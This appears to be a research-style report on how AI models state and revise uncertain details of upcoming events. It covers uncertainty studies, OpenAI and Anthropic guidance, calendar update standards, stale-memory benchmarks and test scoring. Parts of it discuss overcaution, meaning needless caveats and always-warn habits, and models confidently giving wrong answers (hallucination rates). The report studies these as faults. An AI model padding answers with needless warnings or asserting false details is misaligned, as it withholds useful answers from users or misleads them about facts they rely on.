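For schedules, the choice between the two forms should depend on who is uncertain. "I'm not sure" fits when the assistant couldn't open the league's website and is relying on an old article. It would be misleading for the match on 19 December, because the assistant knows what the league has listed and the broadcaster hasn't decided. "The broadcaster hasn't chosen yet" is accurate and shows the user that asking another assistant won't help.

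Telling people that a figure is uncertain reduced their trust only slightly in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with no uncertainty, with a numerical range or with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, and the small drop in their trust in the numbers and the source occurred mostly when it was verbal. A bare "details may change" is closer to the verbal form, while "5.30 pm or 8 pm" is closer to a range. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiments dealt with uncertainty about present or past figures, and a kick-off time can change in the future.

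Weather forecasts are a closer comparison. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company, deciding each night whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they froze. Across three experiments, players who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but combining it with a probability gave the best results. That supports pairing the broadcaster's one-in-five choice with a suggestion about trains. However, the players could learn what the probabilities meant by making the same kind of decision many times, and somebody who asks about one match can't.

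In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations and sources affected 308 participants' reliance on an AI assistant's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the assistant gave sources. This favours naming the source over explaining at length how the assistant reached its answer.

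Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, compared low, medium and high levels of expressed uncertainty and found that the medium level led to the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance. They divided 156 people into six groups, an average of 26 in each, so the result needs repeating before anybody designs an assistant around it. A fixed medium level would also be wrong for schedules, because the assistant should express almost no doubt about Owen Pryce and a good deal about the lantern fair.

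*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), however, found that users relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the models marked them as certain. When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the models' confident answers were wrong. That error rate is probably out of date, since the models were older than those in use in late 2026, but the finding about users may hold for longer.

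These experiments support naming a source and matching the wording to the level of confidence, but none of them tested a detail that was right when the participant read it and changed afterwards. It is still unknown whether people will check again after 10 December because an assistant suggested it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

The section on expressing uncertainty in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives the rule of thumb that a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The model should consider how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could cause, the same two factors as in the rule for caveats above. The section lists outdated information and predictions about the future as separate causes of uncertainty, and these correspond closely to staleness risk and revision risk.

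OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't settle when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −5 and −20 points, and let p be the chance that the answer is right. A confident answer then beats a hedged one when:

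10p − 20(1 − p) > 8p − 5(1 − p)

This is true when p is above 15/17, or about 88%. If the user is about to spend money and a confident wrong answer loses 100 points, the threshold rises to about 98%. The match has an 80% chance of starting at 8 pm, so the assistant should hedge in both cases. A hedged answer is better than no answer when 8p is greater than 5(1 − p), which means p is above about 38%. On these numbers, the assistant should not offer even a hedged date for the lantern fair, because the date has only about a 33% chance of being right.

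The assistant can often avoid this choice by describing the schedule instead of predicting the start. "It's listed for 8 pm, and the broadcaster has until Thursday to move it" is true on 6 December whatever the broadcaster decides. In OpenAI's ranking, it counts as a confident right answer about the schedule. So does "the council hasn't announced a fair", provided the assistant has looked in the right place.

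OpenAI's advice is that, by default, the model should express doubt in ordinary language, with phrases such as "If my information is up to date", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. Avoiding percentages makes sense when the number would come from the model's own impression, but less sense when it comes from a count of past schedule changes, as with a league that has moved one Sunday evening game in eight. "One in eight" is also ordinary language, so using it probably keeps to the spirit of the rule.

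The examples also show that an as-of date is not enough on its own. In one, a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", and the model knows from earlier conversations that the user follows the San Francisco baseball team. OpenAI approves of an answer that begins "As of August 2023". The example is about choosing the right team, and the answer is honest about its date, but a roster that was more than two years old when OpenAI published the document would be of little use to somebody going to a game. In another example, the approved answer follows a web search and gives Paraguay's population as "approximately 6,972,807" as of 8 January 2025. That is far too precise for an estimate, and in the same section OpenAI tells the model to use round numbers when it is unsure.

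OpenAI has since revised the document several times. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A question about the date of an unannounced festival contains such a premise. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the whole document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

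The same revision retired most of the detailed guidance on style. The principle of being open about uncertainty survives, but it is safer to treat the specific phrases and the advice on percentages in the 2025 text as an example of a policy than as OpenAI's current rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI classed the 2025 section on uncertainty as a guideline, and guidelines are still weak defaults that a user can override implicitly, as someone who writes "just the time, please" arguably does.

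ChatGPT may not follow every rule in the Model Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect" the document. In OpenAI's compliance tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, but that score covers the whole document, so a model could score that high and still handle uncertainty badly.

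Anthropic's guidance is more general. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, share relevant information by default, and avoid being deliberately vague. It also lists needless caveats among the familiar faults of an overcautious assistant. It doesn't rank outcomes or give approved phrases for a kick-off time, so Claude has to judge which caveats are needless. Under either company's principles, the weak answer about Owen Pryce expresses too much doubt and the one about the lantern fair too little.

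### One plain answer or the whole truth

Some people think an assistant should simply answer the question. Somebody who asks when a match starts wants a time, and most matches start when the league says they will. Users also complain about hedging. In March 2026, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model, partly to reduce unnecessary caveats, and said the change directly reflected user feedback. On the day it published the reorganised Model Spec, it also made GPT-6's answers more concise for people on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Zhou and colleagues found that, in the data companies use to train models, human raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

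These preferences deserve weight, but raters normally judge an answer as soon as they have read it. On 6 December, "8 pm" looks better than an answer that includes a sentence about the broadcaster. Someone who relies on it and arrives at 7.30 pm on 19 December to find the match nearly over would rate it differently. Feedback collected on the day of the answer therefore fully reflects the annoyance of reading a caveat but underestimates the harm of leaving one out.

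The opposite view is that the caveat is part of the truth, which seems right for a provisional detail. The broadcaster's power to move the match is as much a fact about the schedule as the 8 pm listing. An assistant that knows both but gives only the time leaves out something the user would want to know before buying a train ticket. The argument is much weaker for a confirmed detail, where the caveat would only remind the user that plans sometimes change.

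The two views are closer than they seem, because most questions about upcoming events concern details with no decision pending, and for those a plain answer with a source is enough. When a decision is pending, the answer usually needs only a few extra words, as in "8 pm for now, but the broadcaster decides on Thursday." A user who wants only the time gets it in the first two words.

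## When the schedule changes after the answer

A correct answer can cause trouble later if somebody keeps a copy of it. In the example of the match on 19 December, the user asks on 6 December and the league moves the kick-off from 8 pm to 5.30 pm on the 10th. By then the old time may be in four places:

- the conversation, which the user reopens a week later to ask when to leave home
- the assistant's memory, a store of notes about the user that it draws on in later conversations
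- the user's calendar, or a train ticket the user bought because of the answer
- a reminder set for 6 pm, two hours before the old kick-off

The reminder would go off half an hour into the match.

When a user reopens a conversation, the model reads its earlier answer, and nothing in the text contradicts it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with gaps between messages. When deciding whether to use a tool again, the models often failed to account for the time that had passed, so they relied too much or too little on what was already in the conversation.

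The time since the answer is only a rough guide to whether the assistant should check again. If the user returns on 9 December, 8 pm is very probably still right, because the broadcaster has not chosen yet. By 11 December the decision date has passed, so the assistant should look again.

### How calendar software handles a change

Calendar apps already have a way to replace old details. They exchange events in a format called *iCalendar* (RFC 5545; Desruisseaux, 2009), which defines a permanent identifier for each event (UID), a revision number that starts at 0 (SEQUENCE) and a status, which can be tentative, confirmed or cancelled. A companion standard, *iCalendar Transport-Independent Interoperability Protocol (iTIP)* (Daboo, 2009), sets the rules for sending updates.

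If the league published its fixtures this way, it would send three messages about the match, all with the same identifier:

| Sent | SEQUENCE | Start | STATUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | 0 | 3 pm | TENTATIVE |
| 18 November | 1 | 8 pm | TENTATIVE |
| 10 December | 2 | 5.30 pm | CONFIRMED |

Because the identifier stays the same, the app updates the existing entry instead of adding a second match. The league must raise the revision number whenever it changes the start time, the status, or anything else that could affect whether people can attend, such as moving the match to a distant stadium.

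The app keeps the version with the highest revision number, whatever order the messages arrive in. If the November message is delayed until 12 December, the app ignores it because it already has revision 2. Web pages rarely have revision numbers, so an assistant has to work out from the wording which of two press releases replaced the other.

If the pitch freezes on 18 December, the league sends a cancellation with the number 3. Daboo gives a similar example of a baseball game that moves by an hour and is then called off because one team forfeits. iCalendar has no status for a postponed event, but the labels for web pages include one. A published event must have a start time, so a league with no new date has to cancel the entry or leave it at the old time, marked as tentative.

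A reminder moves with the match only if it is set relative to kick-off. Desruisseaux allows an alarm to be relative to the start of the event or fixed at a particular time. An alarm for two hours before kick-off moves from 6 pm to 3.30 pm when the league's update arrives, but one fixed at 6 pm stays there. An assistant that turns "remind me two hours before" into "6 pm on 19 December" has set a fixed alarm.

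Bookings are harder to update. The user's calendar can link a train journey to the match, but under the standard, what happens when the match moves depends on the calendar program. The program could warn the user that the train now arrives too late, but it can't exchange the ticket.

All this works only if the entry came from the league. If the assistant creates its own entry for "Match, 8 pm", that entry gets a new identifier and the league's updates won't match it. The user would then have either an old entry or two entries with different times. Subscribing the user to the league's calendar is better. *New Properties for iCalendar* (Daboo, 2016) added fields for the address from which to refresh a calendar and the suggested minimum time between checks, which help with this. Its example interval is a week, which is fine in October but could leave the change of 10 December unnoticed until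 the 17th.

### What an assistant's memory would need

A note such as "User is going to the match at 8 pm on 19 December" has none of the information that lets a calendar app replace an old time. A more useful note would have these fields:

| Field | For this match |
|---|---|
| Event | The league's identifier for the match |
| Detail | Kick-off at 8 pm UK time, provisional |
| Source | The league's fixture list |
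| As-of date | 6 December 2026 |
| Recheck | After the decision on 10 December, and on the morning of the match |
| What depends on it | The 6 pm reminder and the train |

The assistant takes recheck times from the organiser's published rules if there are any, and otherwise from an estimated hazard rate. When a recheck time has passed, it should search again rather than answer from the note. The note's last field lists what else to fix if the event's time has changed.

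The identifier matters because it lets a new value replace the old one. *TEPA* (2026) compared ways of storing facts that change during a conversation. Systems that kept only the latest value for each fact answered 89% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for one that kept the old values alongside the new. A plain overwrite did as well as *TEPA*'s more elaborate method on this test, where the latest value was always correct. The latest value on the open web may be wrong, so an assistant should decide which page to believe before it overwrites a note.

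### Whether assistants notice that a memory is out of date

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented scenarios. In each, a user states a fact in a long chat history and later says something that implies the fact is no longer true. In half, both statements are about the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the link is indirect, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

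The researchers asked three questions about each scenario. The first was directly about whether the old fact still held. The second assumed that it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day". The third was an ordinary request that depended on the new fact, such as one for a commuting plan for the week. The table averages the results for the two kinds of scenario.

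| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The second column matters most for schedules, because somebody planning a trip will probably ask which train to catch for an 8 pm kick-off, not whether the match is still at 8 pm. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best ordinary model in the test, usually answered as if the outdated assumption were still true.

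Adding a memory tool helped little in most cases. LightMem was the best of the five existing tools that Chao and colleagues tested. When they asked directly about the old fact, it found the new information 77.5% of the time but ranked the old information first 88.2% of the time. The problem began when LightMem saved the new information. The old entry was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating.

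CUPMEM, a prototype built by Chao and colleagues, checks related memories whenever new information arrives and keeps each one, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or unresolved. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, a large gain for an old and fairly weak model. But even with CUPMEM, the model still failed most of the ordinary requests. The researchers also designed CUPMEM to fix failures they had found with the same test, so it may do less well elsewhere.

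The choice of model also matters. In one *StaleBench* (2026) comparison, the current value came first in the search results for 79% of queries when one model managed the updates, and for 59% when a smaller model did. A larger model isn't necessarily safer, though, because *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports that the effect of stale memories can reverse direction with model size.

The changes in *STALE* are harder to detect than a typical schedule change, because the user never says outright that anything has changed, whereas a league normally announces the new time. Some of its answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away, though the user could have been on holiday. But the test is too easy in one respect, because the new information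 is always in the chat history. A model with a perfect score would still have 8 pm in its memory on 11 December unless something made it check the fixture list.

### Keeping to the right date in a conversation

When a user reopens a conversation at a later date, they are usually still asking about the same event. If they had been asking about the January 2027 awards ceremony and now ask who is singing, the assistant should answer about that ceremony, not the 2026 one.

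*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) tested a similar skill with questions about the past. Its benchmark, ChronoScope, has 1,469,628 short series of questions that software generated from Wikidata. The first question in a series gives a date, for example by asking who was prime minister in 2010, and later questions often leave it out. The researchers measured how often models were right and how often they "drifted", giving the present-day answer when the correct one for the period was different.

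Of the nine models, GPT-4 gave the most correct answers:

| What GPT-4 could see | Answers right | Whole series right | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions with correct answers | 44.1% | 6.1% | 16.3% |
| Earlier questions with its own answers | 29.4% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Only the current question | 19.2% | 1.2% | 29.2% |

Errors built up as the series got longer. When GPT-4 had to rely on its own answers, it got the last question right in 35.2% of two-question series and 12.1% of five-question series.

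The low scores are partly due to the obscurity of the facts, so drift is the better measure of whether the models lost track of the date. The drift in the last row is hardly a fault, because a model can't work out which year the user means without seeing the earlier questions. The drift in the first row is more worrying. Atri and colleagues describe it as roughly 2% to 8%, but their table shows 16% to 23% for the three commercial models. All three are now old, and none of the questions was about a future event, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current assistants would confuse two editions of a ceremony.

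The models did well when the question repeated the date. This suggests that the assistant can take an easy precaution by writing "the awards ceremony on 24 January 2027" in full in every search and saved note, even if the user has stopped mentioning the date.

### Scheduled checks and alerts

Some assistants can check again before the user returns. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, users can set up monitoring tasks, which look for changes and send a notification when they find a relevant one. These tasks can use information from earlier runs and stop when a condition is met, such as the start of the match.

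Free users can have three active tasks and run each at most once a day, at a rough time such as "morning". Most paid plans allow 5 to 15 tasks, with checks up to once an hour and exact delivery times. Many paid plans also let an incoming Gmail message start a task, which would be useful if a ticket seller emails its customers about changes.

A daily check would find the change of 10 December by the 11th, eight days before the match. It would be much less useful if the league called the match off at 2 pm on the day of the match. Checking every hour from 6 December until the match would take more than 300 runs, most of them pointless. Checking once on 11 December and again on the morning of the match would cover the most likely changes and fit within the free plan.

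Alerts can also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI warns that inactive tasks may pause automatically, and deleting the conversation attached to a task also pauses it. A user who asked for an alert may reasonably take silence to mean nothing has changed, so it would be safer for the assistant to confirm the time on the morning of the match even if it is the same.

### When to volunteer a correction

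In a reopened conversation the user is already reading, so a correction costs almost nothing. The assistant should give it whenever the old detail affects what the user is doing, even if they haven't asked about it. A notification is different because it interrupts them. It is worth sending when:

chance that the user would otherwise rely on the old detail × loss avoided > cost of the interruption

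Suppose that 60% of users would hear about the new kick-off some other way and that an interruption takes 1 minute of a user's time. By the earlier figures, a wrong answer wastes 50 minutes for a traveller and 1 minute for somebody who is only curious. Before subtracting the interruption, an alert therefore saves the traveller an average of 20 minutes and the curious user 0.4, so the assistant should alert only the traveller. If it doesn't know whether a user will travel, an alert is worthwhile when the chance is above about 3%.

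That threshold is low because the match moved by two and a half hours. Many changes matter less, or only to some people. A change of television channel matters to somebody watching at home but not to somebody with a ticket. Daboo recommends that calendar software compare the old and new versions of an event and decide whether to notify the user, perhaps based on the user's preferences. If an assistant sends an alert for every edit to a fixture page, people will probably turn alerts off.

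False corrections are a stronger reason for caution. If a daily check misreads the fixture page 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm over 13 days is about 12%. With a 20% chance of a real change, more than a third of the alerts would be false, and each would replace a correct time with a wrong one. Reading the page again before sending the alert would help, but the model may make the same mistake twice. Ordinary software that compares the start times in two schedule snapshots would be a better second check.

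A good correction gives the new detail first and explains what happened:

> The match now kicks off at 5.30 pm. It was listed for 8 pm when you asked on 6 December, but the league moved it on the 10th. Your 6 pm reminder would be too late. Shall I change it to 3.30 pm?

In the second sentence, the assistant tells the user that the schedule changed and that its first answer was not a mistake. If the assistant had misread the page on 6 December, it should say that instead, because the user may want to check other things it told them.

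The assistant should also ask before it exchanges a train ticket, since that costs money and the user may have other plans. In ChatGPT, a task that needs approval for an action pauses until the user reviews it. The assistant should therefore alert the user to the new time before it tries to change any booking. Otherwise, the user may not learn of it until they next look at their tasks.

The assistant can avoid much of this guesswork by offering an alert in its first answer. On 6 December it could add, "Would you like me to check on Friday and tell you if the time has changed?" A traveller will probably say yes, and somebody who was only curious can ignore the question.

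## How to test such answers

On 6 December, the assistant said the match on 19 December would kick off at 8 pm, the time the league then listed, but it started at 5.30 pm. A fair test of such an answer needs both the listed time and the actual time, so someone has to save the listed time before the league overwrites it.

### Two answer keys

The schedule key is what the deciding source listed on the query date. The outcome key is what happened on the day of the event. An answer can match one and not the other:

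| Answer on 6 December | Schedule key (8 pm) | Outcome key (5.30 pm) |
|---|---|---|
| "8 pm" | Right | Wrong |
| "5.30 pm" | Wrong | Right |
| "3 pm" | Wrong | Wrong |

Nobody had chosen 5.30 pm by 6 December, so the second answer matched the outcome only by luck. The assistant may have repeated a fan's guess or misread another fixture. A tester with only the outcome key would reward that luck and penalise the assistant that read the league's list correctly. The schedule key alone is also inadequate, because it gives "8 pm, definitely" the same mark as an answer that mentions the broadcaster's decision.

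The two answer keys agree for most events, so a test with only one key can seem to work well. They disagree only on details that changed, which are what the test is meant to check.

Ordinary factual tests have a milder version of this problem. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five popular benchmarks, published between 2017 and 2023, against facts found online in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the benchmarks' answers to time-sensitive questions no longer matched. A model can then lose marks for giving the current answer, as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark.

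Those percentages are probably somewhat too high. Human checks found that the software used to look up current facts was right about 90% of the time, so some of the apparent ageing comes from the software's errors. The 64% is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would match half of the answers. Ageing alone is unlikely to have reversed nearly two-thirds of them.

An answer key for questions about schedules has to keep every listing, along with the dates on which it was current. Updating the answers, the usual remedy when they go out of date, is not enough.

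### A test that starts before the event

A tester can collect both keys in four steps:

1. Choose the events, and fix the list before anybody knows which details will change.
2. Ask the same question at several lead times, such as eight weeks, four weeks, two weeks, three days and three hours.
3. Save a schedule snapshot just before and just after each answer.
4. Record what happened, following rules written in advance.

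If the organiser has published a decision date, the tester should also ask the day before and the day after, to see whether the assistant becomes more confident once the date has passed.

The second snapshot in step 3 covers the rare case in which the league changes the time while the assistant is answering. The tester can then accept either time.

The list should include details that are final, details still to be decided, cancelled events and unannounced events. The last group shows whether an assistant replaces a missing date with last year's.

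The tester first asks the question as a user would and saves the reply. In a second message, the tester asks for the chance that the detail will hold, the as-of date and the source. Few replies would otherwise include a percentage, since OpenAI's 2025 guidance told models to avoid percentages unless somebody asked for them. The tester should judge the wording from the first reply only, because a request for a probability may make the assistant more careful than it would be with an ordinary user.

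Each part of the answer then gets its own score:

| Part of the answer | What the tester compares it with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The reported detail | The snapshot from the query date | Share right |
| The chance that it will hold | What happened | Brier score |
| The as-of date | The date of the evidence the assistant used | Days too early or too late |
| The source | The deciding source for that detail | Share that cite it, and share whose cited page supports the answer |

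Adding these scores into one total would hide what went wrong. An assistant that reads the current fixture list but is always 100% certain needs a different fix from one that makes sensible forecasts from last year's list.

Some evidence suggests that tests should score dates separately. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TDBench, which generates questions from databases that record when each fact was true. It scores the dates in a model's explanation as well as the answer. The paper's 2025 version reports that scoring only the answers can miss a large portion of responses with invalid dates. In the awards example, an assistant might correctly name Owen Pryce as host but date the announcement to 14 October, the day the broadcaster named Ruth Hallam. A test that scores only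 the name would pass this answer, but a user comparing it with an older page could not tell which announcement came last.

An assistant that reports the wrong time will usually lose marks twice, because its forecast about that time will fail too. To separate the two faults, the tester can give two Brier scores, one for all questions and one for only those where the reported detail matched the snapshot.

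### Scoring the stated chance

For the Brier score, the tester codes each detail as 1 if it held and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (stated chance − outcome)²

An assistant cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating. If 74% of details of a certain kind hold, an assistant that gives each one a probability p of holding will score 0.1924 + (p − 0.74)² on average, where lower is better. The average score is lowest, at 0.1924, when the assistant says 74%, and rises to 0.2365 when it says 95%.

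Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated chances and results across groups of answers, and larger groups count for more.

This example shows how the two measures differ. A tester follows 100 events. In 50 of them the detail is locked, meaning the organiser has no decision left to make, and 49 of these details hold. In the other 50 it is open, and 37 hold. Three assistants report every schedule correctly, so all get full marks on the schedule key, but they state different chances that the details will hold.

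| Chance given to locked details | Chance given to open details | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.129 | 0.09 |
| 86% | 86% | 0.120 | 0 |
| 98% | 75% | 0.106 | 0.005 |

In the first row, 86 details held and 14 did not, so the Brier score is (86 × 0.05² + 14 × 0.95²) ÷ 100 = 0.1285. In the third row, the locked details contribute 49 × 0.02² + 1 × 0.98² = 0.98, and the open ones contribute 37 × 0.25² + 13 × 0.75² = 9.625, so the score is (0.98 + 9.625) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.106.

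The assistant in the second row has zero calibration error because 86% of all the details held, even though it doesn't distinguish locked details from open ones. It would rank first on calibration error alone, but the third assistant has the best Brier score.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score that explains this ranking:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

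The calibration term is the average squared gap between stated chances and results. Resolution measures how far the groups' results differ from the overall rate, and uncertainty depends only on the events. Here uncertainty is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204 for all three assistants. Poor calibration adds 0.0081 to the first assistant's score, and its resolution is zero. The third assistant's calibration term is almost zero, and resolution lowers its score by 0.0144. Nearly two-thirds of the third assistant's advantage over the first therefore comes from distinguishing locked details from open ones, which it can do by reading the organiser's rules.

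Luck could explain these differences. The gap between the first and third assistants is 0.022, but with 100 independent events its 95% margin of error is about 0.025, so the tester couldn't rule out that the first assistant is just as good. With 400 events the margin would fall to about 0.012. Luck also affects calibration error in small groups. If an assistant correctly gives 50 events a 75% chance, the share that hold will typically differ from 75% by about five percentage points, so the third assistant's calibration error of 0.005 is partly luck.

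### Counting needless caveats

The Brier score takes no account of wording. "Owen Pryce, 98%" and "Owen Pryce, 98%, but please check official sources as details may change" get the same score, so the test needs a separate measure of caveats:

needless-caveat rate = settled details with a warning ÷ all settled details

missing-caveat rate = open details without a warning ÷ all open details

The tester has to report both rates, since an assistant can get a perfect score on either one by always warning or never warning. Suppose three assistants answer the questions about the 100 events:

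| Assistant's habit | Warnings on 50 locked details | Warnings on 50 open details | Needless | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Looks for a pending decision | 3 | 46 | 6% | 8% |

The tester should judge whether a warning is needless by what the assistant could have known on the query date. One of the 50 locked details did change, but nothing distinguished it from the other 49 beforehand. If the tester counted a warning on that detail as justified, an assistant that always warns would get credit for it.

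The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a warning. "Details may change" counts, but "As of 6 December" and the name of a source don't, because they describe the evidence. For open details, the tester should note whether the warning includes the reason for a possible change and a date to check again. Otherwise, a bare warning would score as high as a useful one. Two people can independently label a sample of replies, and software can label the rest if its labels on the sample match theirs often enough.

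Some test questions should be about past events, such as who hosted last year's ceremony. Answers to these questions don't need a warning that details may change, whatever one thinks about how settled an upcoming event is.

### What existing tests cover

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreshQA, one of the first tests of current knowledge. Its questions need up-to-date knowledge, and they include some about fast-changing facts and some with false premises. More than 50,000 human judgements showed that all the models of the time struggled with both of these kinds. FreshQA has about 600 questions, and its maintainers update the answers weekly, according to a comparison in *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

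Few questions in such sets concern the future. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Temporal Dimensions in Natural Language Queries*, Lauriola (2026) took samples of 1,000 questions from four sets and had a language model sort them by how they relate to time.

| Question set | About the future, answer already known | About the future, answer unknown |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| RealtimeQA | 4.3% | 2.3% |
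| SituatedQA | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| MS MARCO | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Scheduled details would fall mostly in the first column, where Lauriola's example is the host of the 2028 Olympics. The percentages are rough. A person who checked 200 questions agreed with 93% of the model's labels of this kind, and a 7% error rate could easily distort categories this small. It is also unclear how a sample of 1,000 came from a set of about 600 questions. But even if the true shares were twice as high, questions about the future would still be a small minority.

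Lauriola also tested three models on multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a set built from current news. The largest, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered 47.6% of questions with a known future answer and 59.0% of questions about the past. The smallest model did slightly better on the known-future questions (42.9%) than on those about the past (41.8%), although Lauriola concludes that the known-future questions were harder for all three models. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because there were only 42 known-future questions and Qwen's score on them has a margin of about 15 points either way.

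The taxonomy has no category for scheduled details. Lauriola first defines a question as time-sensitive if its correct answer depends on the date it is asked, then offers a simpler condition that the question must refer to a different period when asked on a different date. "When does the match on 19 December 2026 start?" always refers to the same day, but the correct answer changed on 10 December, so the question is time-sensitive only under the first definition. Lauriola's "expiration", the time for which an answer should remain valid, comes closer to what is needed. It has a category for answers with a predictable end date, though the example is the World Cup winner, whose title lasts until the next tournament.

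*DailyQA* (Cheng and Dou, 2025) is the closest thing to a dated answer key for schedules. Its software reads the edit history of the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages and turns recent changes into about 3,000 new questions a week. Because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, the software can find what the answer to each question was on any date.

In one test, models answered one week's questions with the date set to 19 January 2025. Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, was right 14% of the time from memory and 51% in its best setup with search. In that setup, its reply contained the right answer for 69% of the questions whose answers changed rarely and 30% of those whose answers kept changing. Newer models would probably do better on both kinds of question, but a gap this large is a good reason to report the results separately.

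DailyQA would need some changes before it could test answers about schedules. A Wikipedia edit doesn't always mean that something happened in the world, as the sample question about the elevation of a small town in Montana shows. Wikipedia's editors also learn of a new kick-off time after the league has set it. A tester could apply DailyQA's method to the league's own pages and keep only the events that haven't happened yet.

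The main tests differ in what they use as an answer key:

| Test | Size | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | About 600 questions | Answers updated weekly |
| DailyQA | About 3,000 new questions a week | An answer for every date |
| TDBench | Varies with the database | Facts with the periods when they were true |
| OKBench | About 2,000 questions a run | One day's news |
| FutureX | 500 events | What happened |

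None of these tests measures how well an assistant estimates the chance that an organiser will change an announced detail before the event. LiveNewsBench and RecencyQA don't either. LiveNewsBench tests answers about recent news, and RecencyQA tests judgments of how soon an answer is likely to change for any reason. FutureX and ForecastBench both test predictions about near-future events, but neither is built around checking a current listing and then estimating whether it will stay accurate.

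Li and colleagues left forecasting out of OKBench because there is often no database where a model could look up the true answer to a forecast, which partly explains this divide. Answering a question about a scheduled detail involves both looking up the current listing and predicting whether it will change, so testing only one of these tasks is not enough.

In OKBench, Li and colleagues' software generated and checked 2,350 questions from one day's news for only $4.21. It gives each set an identifier that includes the date and the version of the model that wrote it, so others can test on exactly the same questions. A schedule test could also generate its questions automatically and label them this way, but somebody would still have to save the snapshots and wait for the events.

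### How often models guess

When a model doesn't know an answer, it can admit that or guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, measures this over a broad range of factual subjects. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives its size as 3,000 questions without multiple-choice options. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is:

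wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rates vary widely. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October, Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its newer Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' results page also lists Carbon at 4% with medium effort, so the effort setting can matter as much as the model.

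A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, and a model that refused every question would score 0%. The rate can also be high when most answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Since it did not get 21% right, its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%, close to Astra's.

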